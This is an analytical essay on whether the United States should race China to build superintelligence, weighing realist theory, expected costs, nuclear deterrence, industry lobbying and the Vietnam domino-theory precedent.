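John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives a reason to race that doesn't depend on any claim about the Chinese Communist Party. He argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no authority protects states from each other, that every great power can hurt the others, and that none can ever be certain what the others intend. The strongest state is therefore the safest, and a state that understands this will look for chances to gain power even if it only wants to survive. On this theory, the United States should judge China by its capabilities, whatever assurances its government gives.

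Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame defended the claim about uncertainty in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). Foreigners can't observe leaders' intentions directly, so they have to infer them from evidence such as a state's declarations, form of government and military behaviour. Rosato argues that each of these is compatible with both good and bad intentions. For example, an aggressor has good reason to talk peacefully, and may keep its forces small while it waits for a better moment. Future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders and their circumstances change.

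An American president can't be certain what Xi Jinping wants, and has even less idea who will be governing China in 2040, but may still know something about China's intentions. Charles Glaser argues that states can learn about each other's motives from actions that a greedy state would be less willing to take than a state that only wants security. Accepting limits on the weapons needed for an attack, for example, is a much bigger sacrifice for a state that plans to attack than for one that doesn't. If a state accepts such limits, observers should think it less likely to be greedy, though they may still be wrong.

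Rosato could answer that a greedy state would make even large sacrifices to lull its rival if it stood to gain enough, and hardly any gain could be larger than permanent dominance. This makes signals about superintelligence less informative than signals about conventional weapons such as tanks. They still have some value, because a greedy state that really gave up its largest data centres would also give up its best chance of dominance.

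Glaser raises another objection in his 1990s article *Realists as Optimists*. Competing has its own dangers, though someone who plans for the worst tends to assume it is the cautious choice. A state can lose an arms race, and even if it wins, it may face a more frightened and dangerous rival. Uncertainty about China is therefore a reason to compare the harm of racing by mistake with the harm of holding back by mistake, and it doesn't tell us in advance which is worse.

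Mearsheimer's logic applies to Beijing as well. If states can never trust each other's intentions, China should ignore every American promise to use superintelligence only for defence, and do whatever it can to prevent an American lead. Anyone who justifies racing in this way should expect China to be a very determined rival, and count that against racing.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose that falling behind a greedy China would cost the United States 100, in some unit of national misfortune, and that racing against a China that would otherwise have held back would cost 10, mostly in wasted money. If p is the probability that China is greedy, the expected cost of holding back is 100p and that of racing is 10(1 − p). Racing is better if

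100p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/110, about 9 per cent.

An official who is 90 per cent sure that China wants only security should still race. I think many people mean this when they say that China's intentions don't matter.

 

The answer changes if the harm from a needless race is 60, because racing provokes a peaceful rival or makes it more likely that somebody loses control of an AI. The threshold is then 60/160, or 37.5 per cent. An official who puts the chance that China is greedy at 27 per cent should race under the first set of numbers and hold back under the second, even though her view of China is the same. The threshold also rises if falling behind would be less disastrous.

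| Cost of falling behind a greedy rival | Cost of a needless race | Race if the chance of greed is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 60 | 75% |

Nobody can measure these harms, so the thresholds are only as accurate as the guesses used to set them. But they do show that someone who thinks the United States should race whatever China intends must believe both that falling behind would be catastrophic and that racing is fairly safe.

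### A frightened rival builds too

The calculation assumes that a China seeking only security would hold back if America did. Some advocates of racing deny this, because a frightened government might not believe in American restraint, or might want superintelligence in case the restraint ended. Suppose an official thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that China is greedy, and a 25 per cent chance that a merely frightened China would build superintelligence anyway. The chance of a Chinese superintelligence if America holds back is then 44 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25). This is above the 37.5 per cent threshold, so it seems that the official should race.

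But a superintelligence should be less dangerous in the hands of a state that wants only security than in the hands of one that wants to dominate. If the harm from falling behind a frightened China is 40 rather than 100, the expected harm is 32.5 from holding back and 33.75 from racing, so the two are nearly equal. To restore the figure of 100, the official has to add that China's aims would grow once it was ahead, or that it would disarm the United States just to feel safe. Both are possible, but both are claims about China's intentions, and the argument was supposed to hold whatever China intends.

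Whether a frightened state builds also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the contest as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

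The bar is that low because the model assumes that being left behind is only slightly worse than an open race. If being left behind were worth −20, the state would need to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. The model also assumes that both states mainly want to survive. Katzke and Futerman adopt this assumption because advocates of racing describe America's own motives that way, but many of those advocates think China's motives are different. The trust dilemma is therefore a poor reply to someone who thinks China is greedy, though it is a good one to someone who expects China to build out of fear whatever the United States does.

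China's ability to keep advancing matters as well as its intentions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. It estimates that without American models and methods to follow, they would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. If American companies kept building but delayed each release by an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink. Limiting the computing power American companies can use would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, America can slow down more than Amodei's rule suggests before China overtakes it.

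### How much a lead would win

Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world unless it achieved clear nuclear superiority, which he considered unlikely. Much of the fear of falling behind depends on whether superintelligence could provide that superiority. James Fearon doubts that it could in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

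Fearon starts from the point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not managed to coerce it into giving up its weapons. Fearon compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win. An enormous AI-driven economy would therefore help a state much less against a nuclear rival than it would have in a conflict before nuclear weapons.

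To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with superintelligence would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, and the attacker could never rehearse it properly. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, or even by putting missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy ships could not hunt them. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, a desperate state could smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes.

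Fearon admits that an AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat all this. He also objects to arguments in which AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, since no policy could protect against such an AI. Racing for that kind of power would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that deterrence would survive. They quote a comparison that likens humans predicting what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons to gorillas working out how humans might defeat them. A threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, which is a fair objection to treating Fearon's list of countermeasures as proof. But people who are sure that superintelligence would cancel deterrence have the same difficulty predicting what it could do, and the physical obstacles Fearon describes are at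 least real.

His argument allows for smaller losses. He accepts that an AI lead might help a state seize territory its rival does not consider vital, and that China could use better targeting against American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A one-sided ability to disable an enemy's communications could also be very useful in a conventional war, at least for a while. These are serious reasons to keep up with China, but not reasons to think that the free world's survival depends on being first, so they belong in the lower half of the table.

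The same reasoning should reassure Beijing about an American lead, but only if Chinese leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear forces were about to become useless might attack to prevent that.

### The dangers of trying to win

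Unlike Fearon, Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating.

If the advantage would be decisive, China has good reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, perhaps by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. It would hold back only in a few cases. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but the power stations and data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but the race would then have to be so close that the United States had no lead it could use to work on safety. Spying creates a similar difficulty, because China could erase the American lead by stealing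 the work, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

Governments don't reason this neatly. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who can't picture superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and China might feel differently about attacking if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way in America. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could easily end up fighting for other reasons.

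Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger of war is greatest before AGI arrives, when each side is guessing about the other, and that a faster and more open race could shorten this period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a government that believed it was racing for its survival would want to keep its progress secret.

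War is one of three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race. Another is that the United States might lose. A country that provokes a previously relaxed rival into racing may create the competitor that beats it. The third, which they think could be far worse, is that nobody controls the winner's AI. A race leaves less time to work out how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want, draws people and computing power away from that work, and makes the two countries less willing to share what they learn.

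Katzke and Futerman argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, that the rapid improvement needed for a decisive lead would make loss of control more likely, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Even an AI that obeyed orders would give whoever ran it a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, so a race to protect democracy from China could end in a coup in the United States.

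A state might still rationally build superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. The result depends heavily on treating those two outcomes as equally bad. If losing control means human extinction, Chinese dominance is half as bad, and China also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the expected harm from not building falls from 20 to 11, on a scale where extinction is 100. The expected harm from building is 10, so the decision would reverse if haste raised America's own risk from 10 to 12 per cent.

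People differ sharply over how to compare those outcomes. During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red". But when the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The risk of losing control of an AI also changes the earlier calculation. The 37.5 per cent threshold is based on a race doing harm only when China would have held back, but an AI that escapes does damage whether or not China was greedy. If the whole 60 came from that danger, racing would be worthwhile only when the chance that China was greedy was above 60 per cent. If racing against a greedy China also kept the lead only seven times in ten, the threshold would rise to about 86 per cent.

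### Safety from second place

Supporters of racing reply that a greedy China would expose everyone to the same risk, so the United States could not remove it by holding back. They are concerned with who should be building the most powerful AI when the danger arrives. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September 2026 that "You cannot do safety from second place", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

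Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. If so, a careful leader in the AI race would be much safer than a careless one. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

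Aschenbrenner adds that a leader can "cash in" part of its lead by using the extra months to make its AI safe before anyone catches up. It could then press other countries to join an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues find this hard to picture. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either submit or be disarmed with bearable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Since the summer, however, Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House has advocated similar steps across the industry. These measures are useful, but they use up very little of a lead.

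Heck is right that a country in second place can't make the leader careful, since the leader may ignore even good research that the follower publishes on controlling AI. But the leader has nearly the same problem with whoever is behind. The leader's caution protects it only if the follower copies its methods or the leader stops the follower from finishing. The follower has a reason to copy them, since no government wants to lose control of its own AI. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think countries could share AI safety methods in the same way. This doesn't require a large lead, but it does require access to models advanced enough to study.

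Amodei acknowledges that leading also has a drawback, because it speeds up everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers those practices still far from adequate, so he thinks the improvement does not justify the faster race. Amodei also says that a company that is behind can still influence its competitors' safety, though less powerfully. He was writing about companies, and the Chinese government has less reason to imitate American companies, but his point still weakens the case for racing whatever China intends.

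The amount of time that safety work needs may matter most here. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, America's lead might provide most of that time, especially if slowing down in America also slows China. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the work would take many years. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that no American lead is that long, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. Lifland would pause research at once, partly to show Beijing that America was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever America did, he would resume development, but only as fast as America needed to avoid losing. His plan includes racing as a last resort, but Washington would first have to find out what China intends.

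## The view that the Chinese threat is exaggerated for gain at home

Some critics think AI companies and their political allies have helped mislead Washington about Beijing by exaggerating China's ambitions to win contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes furthest, calling the threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". It argues that a patriotic case for AI data centres would help companies overcome local opposition, citing Gallup's finding in spring 2026 that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building them in their area.

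Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the narrower claim that many prominent promoters of the race story "stand to benefit from it directly", for example through investments and permissive rules. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. He also thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He, Lu, Snell and Hashim collected the evidence in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, and Lu retold much of it for general readers in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Lu accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere.

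Lu's article discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. The same foundation funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Lu names among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Lu's criticism is more credible because it targets organisations that share a funder with Transformer. But the foundation worries about AI catastrophes, so it has reason to welcome an attack on a popular argument against regulation.

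### What the companies wanted

The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. China's government did publish a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so Altman may have been exaggerating a real ambition.

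When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in 2018 about the misuse of users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that Zuckerberg's prepared talking points also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2016, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, has found people using the AI race with China to argue against privacy and competition rules and in favour of subsidies.

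Defence companies wanted money more than freedom from rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose head gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. More recent figures for company spending suggest the opposite of Wang's claim. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, about 12 times what Alibaba planned to invest over three years. These figures leave out government spending and come from later years, so they don't prove that Wang was wrong when he spoke.

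In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that they said would help China. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran television advertisements about the AI race. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that another group with technology backers paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

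Such spending shows that companies found the argument useful, but people also spend money on causes they believe in. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Lu calls the race story a lucrative investment thesis for Aschenbrenner, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would have made the same investments.

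### From a company's filing to a bill

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI shows how a company's claim about China can reach Congress. In early 2025, the White House asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied in March, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could hurt the economy and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal rules that would override state laws on the most advanced models. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

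Lawmakers then made the argument themselves. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that May titled "Winning the AI Race", at which Altman was a witness, he said America should beat China through innovation rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats accepted the framing too, and Senator Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found a similar sequence in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and several senators then did the same. The senators may have learned the argument from the witnesses, or they may have invited witnesses who already agreed with them.

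House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and that advertisements warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House passed the bill on 22 May, about ten weeks after OpenAI's filing. Supporters could argue for the ban just by saying that China was racing and that differing state laws would slow American companies, without showing what China's government wanted.

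Congress did not enact the ban, which suggests that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was exaggerating when she told Lu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The companies had more success with the White House. Its Action Plan, published that July, discouraged state regulation and began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. In February 2026, the heads of Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and several other companies were still lobbying to override state laws, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump could deflect Maga criticism of AI* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, supported them, but some in Trump's own movement, including Steve Bannon, opposed them.

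Once most of Washington believes there is a race, even a politician who doubts it may have to act as if it were real. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* describes Chinese scholars who expect any American slowdown to come with measures against Chinese AI companies. Otherwise, politicians who slowed American laboratories would be accused of handing China a victory.

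### Why a real threat would not settle the policy

Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in a race, and asks whether deregulation would help the United States win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that it would. That view holds only if a lead gained by moving faster will last, rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed improves security more than the loss of safeguards harms it.

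Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so he thinks a lead gained by deregulating would soon vanish. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty about who is liable for harm. Without safeguards, dangerous capabilities would reach America's enemies and anyone else who wanted to make a biological weapon.

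His first objection looks weaker in December 2026, since American companies have kept their lead, but his broader point doesn't depend on it. Someone could be convinced that China wants superintelligence and still see no connection between that and OpenAI's request about copyright.

### The American threat in Chinese politics

Abiri finds a comparable, though not identical, pattern in Beijing. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' progress. That month, Chinese regulators published their final rules for generative AI services. They dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that AI output be accurate, but kept strict content controls and mandatory security assessments. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach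 may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

A ministry that simply wanted economic growth might have relaxed the same rules, so the timing doesn't show that fear of America caused the change. Abiri admits that the evidence is circumstantial. Beijing doesn't hold open hearings like those that let outsiders trace an American company's request, so similar lobbying by Chinese companies would be much harder to see.

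China's statements about chips are a clearer sign that its claims about the United States also serve interests at home. Officials say publicly that China has no interest in American chips and that export controls are speeding its drive for self-reliance. In private, analysts admit that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without those chips, according to the Hindustan Times. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about the shortage. The official line helps Chinese chip makers but hurts AI companies that need Nvidia's chips, which would give China its own split between chip makers and chip users.

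### Chip sellers and AI laboratories

American companies disagree about how to respond to the Chinese threat. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips, as part of the strategy Dario Amodei has set out. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked on CNN in 2025, "Does it really matter who gets there first?" and said he didn't think so.

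Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has played down the Chinese threat. Nvidia is one of the companies that profit most from AI, so his position complicates the charge that the industry invented the threat for profit. But Nvidia has customers in China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need chips. Each company's view of China suits its business, so if that is a reason to discount Anthropic's warnings, it applies to Huang's reassurances too.

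David Sacks is a harder case. He has warned that America will stop being the world's leading country if it loses the AI race, and has used that danger to argue against regulation. But he also thinks Nvidia should be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest chips, as Woodhouse points out in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*. Sacks replies that selling China chips gives it less reason to build its own, and that America wins if the world runs on American technology. His argument is coherent if the race is for market share, but much less convincing if the first country to build superintelligence will dominate for good, because Chinese companies could use the chips to build it first.

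The chip sellers have gained influence under Trump. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes this partly to business leaders who could no longer increase their profits much while controls kept them out of foreign markets. His administration approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

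Associated Press' *Fury in Congress Over Huang's Reinstatement as Lawmakers Move Forward With Hearings* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks complained in November that Nvidia had won approvals while trying to influence the debate over chip controls. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang had an interest in agreeing with the senators, who were angry and were investigating how his chips reached China. This makes his statement less credible than it would normally be, even though taking the threat more seriously went against Nvidia's commercial interest.

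### Telling sincere error from salesmanship

A claim can be true even if the speaker gains from making it, but how much it should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the speaker was to make it even if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that China is greedy. An analyst with nothing to gain would call China greedy 80 per cent of the time if it were, and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. If the analyst calls China greedy, the official should raise her estimate to 57 per cent. A company that profits from the threat might call China greedy 95 per cent of the time if it were, and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise her estimate only to 26 per cent. If the company said that China was not greedy, she should lower her estimate to 14 per cent.

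When someone who warns about China stands to gain from the warning, that is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't show that China is harmless. The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a well-known false alarm, though people who profit from selling missiles could also give a true warning.

Many people who take the threat seriously don't sell AI. Feith wants to preserve the chip controls, which he thinks protect America's main advantage. Chan doubts that China is running a single race to AGI, but told Congress that its technological ambitions are real and deserve a response that includes export controls. Alvin Graylin, one of the race's critics, writes for the Asia Society that American strategy "reflects genuine strategic concerns". Money can still influence the public debate even though these people are sincere. Funders can support people who already agree with them,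 so that more of those people take part than otherwise would.

Private records would help show whether people who warn about China believe their own warnings. If a company's internal plans described Chinese laboratories as minor competitors while its lobbyists warned of a threat to civilisation, the warning would look like a sales pitch. Shortly before President Biden left office, his senior aides told Axios reporters on background that they had calculated every move to keep China from beating America in AI. That suggests they believed the threat was real, though they may also have been defending their record.

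We can also ask whether people act on their own warnings when doing so is against their interests. A laboratory that truly feared Chinese theft would spend heavily to protect its models, and would probably accept strict security rules even if they delayed a release. Anyone who cites China only when opposing rules that would cost them money deserves more suspicion.

Another test is whether people who warn about China change their advice when the facts change. David Sacks said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 showed that the race was close and that Trump was therefore right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. If R1 had failed, an opponent of regulation could have argued that America was ahead because it regulated lightly and should continue to do so. Someone who would give the same advice in both cases was not persuaded by evidence about China.

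These tests assess the speaker's honesty. To find out whether a warning is true, officials have to investigate the rival itself, as intelligence agencies did when they looked for the Chinese Manhattan Project that Altman had described.

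## What Vietnam showed about the domino theory

President Dwight Eisenhower gave the domino theory its name on 7 April 1954. France was losing a war in Indochina, its colonial territory of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, to Ho Chi Minh's communist forces, and a reporter asked why the region mattered to Americans. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) first cited its tin, tungsten and rubber, and the people who would come under a dictatorship. He then described a row of dominoes in which knocking over the first would certainly topple the last very quickly. He expected Burma, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Indonesia to follow Indochina. Australia and New Zealand would then be in danger, and Japan, having lost the region it needed for trade, would have to turn to the communist countries "in order to live".

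The domino image covered several different predictions. Malaya might fall because a communist Indochina sent guerrillas there, or because its leaders no longer trusted American protection. Japan might change sides because it lacked customers for its exports, even with no communist troops nearby. Evidence against one of these predictions would not necessarily count against the others.

American officials who used the domino image also tended to assume that communism was a single bloc and that Ho's government in Hanoi served Beijing and Moscow. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, promoted the term "international communism" for this bloc. The historian Lloyd Gardner, who wrote the introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Estimative Products on Vietnam 1948-1975* (2005), thinks the term made it harder for Washington to accept reports that Hanoi was resisting its larger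 allies. Yugoslavia's Tito had already broken with Moscow and was useful as an exception, but a second exception would have cast doubt on the idea of a single bloc.

By 1964 the theory was a standard reason for staying in Vietnam. In a recorded call used in Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*, President Lyndon Johnson told his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that "the dominoes would fall" if America pulled out. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, a policy statement from that year, predicted slightly more cautiously that without a secure, non-communist South Vietnam, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably fall to communism, accommodate communism, or come under the control of forces likely to turn communist later.

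### Doubts inside the government

American analysts doubted the domino theory before it had a name. In October 1950 they estimated that communist control of mainland Southeast Asia would have serious consequences but "would not be critical to US security interests". The Army and the State Department objected that the estimate neglected the long term.

The most direct challenge to the theory was the CIA's *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a 'Domino Effect'* (1964), written that June, nine months before the first American combat troops landed. It argued that other countries were unlikely to turn communist in rapid succession. Every country in the Far East would react to an American failure at the same time, rather than one after another, and only Cambodia might succumb quickly. Communism would take time to spread further, and events could turn against the communists in the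 meantime. American power in the region also rested on bases in the island chain from the Philippines to Japan, which did not depend on Vietnam.

But the analysts still expected a defeat to push Thailand towards neutrality and raise China's prestige. They called the loss "profoundly damaging" to America's position, chiefly because the United States had promised to prevent it "persistently, emphatically, and publicly". Washington had therefore created part of the danger itself, since each speech about how vital Vietnam was made losing it more damaging. Senior officials had the chance to consider this, because William Bundy of the State Department arranged for the memorandum to go out with the papers for a meeting on 15 June.

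Once Johnson had sent combat troops, his officials mostly stopped asking what would happen if America lost. *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (Lawrence, 2011) finds only one detailed study of the question between the escalation of 1965 and the end of Johnson's presidency. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent it to Johnson in September 1967. The 33-page study drew on the opinions of more than 30 CIA officials. They assumed that the war would end in a negotiated settlement and that communists would take over South Vietnam soon afterwards, perhaps within a year. They expected Laos and Cambodia to fall too. They thought that Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia would resist communism if America reassured them, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would stay on the American side.

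The report concluded that the risks were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated". But according to the *Editorial Note* on the report by the State Department's Office of the Historian, it also warned of dissension at home and instability elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

Helms delivered the report in a sealed envelope, and later wrote that even a rumour of its existence would have been "political dynamite". McNamara, who was still running the war, did not see it until years later, when he was researching his memoirs at Johnson's presidential library. Johnson left no clear record of what he thought of it. But eight days after Helms sent it, Johnson asked his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, to tell a group of Australian journalists what would happen if America withdrew. Rostow said that the first crisis would come in the United States, where isolationists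 would triumph. The Soviet Union and China would then take dangerous initiatives, and NATO "could never hold up". This version of the domino theory began with a loss of American self-confidence, so evidence that the Thai or Indonesian government was strong could not count against it.

McNamara (1995) blames ignorance in *Our Government Lacked Experts...on Vietnam*, an extract from his memoir. He admits that he had never visited Indochina and did not understand its history, language or values, and says much the same of President Kennedy and his senior advisers. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the agency, disputes in its opening pages that the government lacked expertise, and points to the CIA's own officers. Both accounts can be right, because the officials who knew most about Vietnam were not the ones deciding whether to fight there.

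### What McNamara heard in Hanoi

In November 1995 McNamara went to Hanoi hoping to show that each side had misread the other. He met General Vo Nguyen Giap, who had commanded the communist forces. "I don't believe we misunderstood you," Giap told him. "You were the enemy; you wished to defeat us." The journalist Karnow (1999) recounts the exchange in *Never Again*, a review of *Argument Without End*, which McNamara and several historians based on this and later meetings.

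The better-known rebuke, about China, came from someone else. In Errol Morris's film, McNamara recalls nearly coming to blows with Nguyen Co Thach, a former foreign minister. As McNamara remembers the wording, he was told that he must never have read a history book, or he would know that the Vietnamese were not pawns of the Chinese or the Russians and had been fighting the Chinese for 1,000 years. Thach is the only Vietnamese speaker McNamara names. Patrick Dugan, writing for the Daily Caller News Foundation, attributes the remark to "an aged general", perhaps confusing Thach with Giap. The film puts the quarrel under the heading 1995. McNamara says it happened at noon "on the first day", which would also fit a four-day conference in June 1997, where Thach led the Vietnamese side.

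Shipler (1997), in *Robert McNamara and the Ghosts of Vietnam*, reported on that conference for The New York Times Magazine. Tran Quang Co, a former deputy foreign minister, listed four American mistakes: Washington had taken a temporary dividing line for a border between two countries, underestimated the nationalism of the revolution, thought that Hanoi wanted to undermine its neighbours, and misjudged Vietnam's relations with China and the Soviet Union. McNamara agreed with much of this. He said the Kennedy administration had believed, "I think incorrectly", that Ho's government was a pawn of the communist powers.

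The Vietnamese had old grievances against the Soviet Union and China. After they defeated the French in 1954, these allies wanted better relations with the West and pushed them to accept the partition of their country. Karnow reports that one participant still called the agreement "a disaster for us". By the late 1950s, American analysts had noticed some of the tension and wrote that Hanoi hoped to balance Beijing's influence with closer ties to Moscow.

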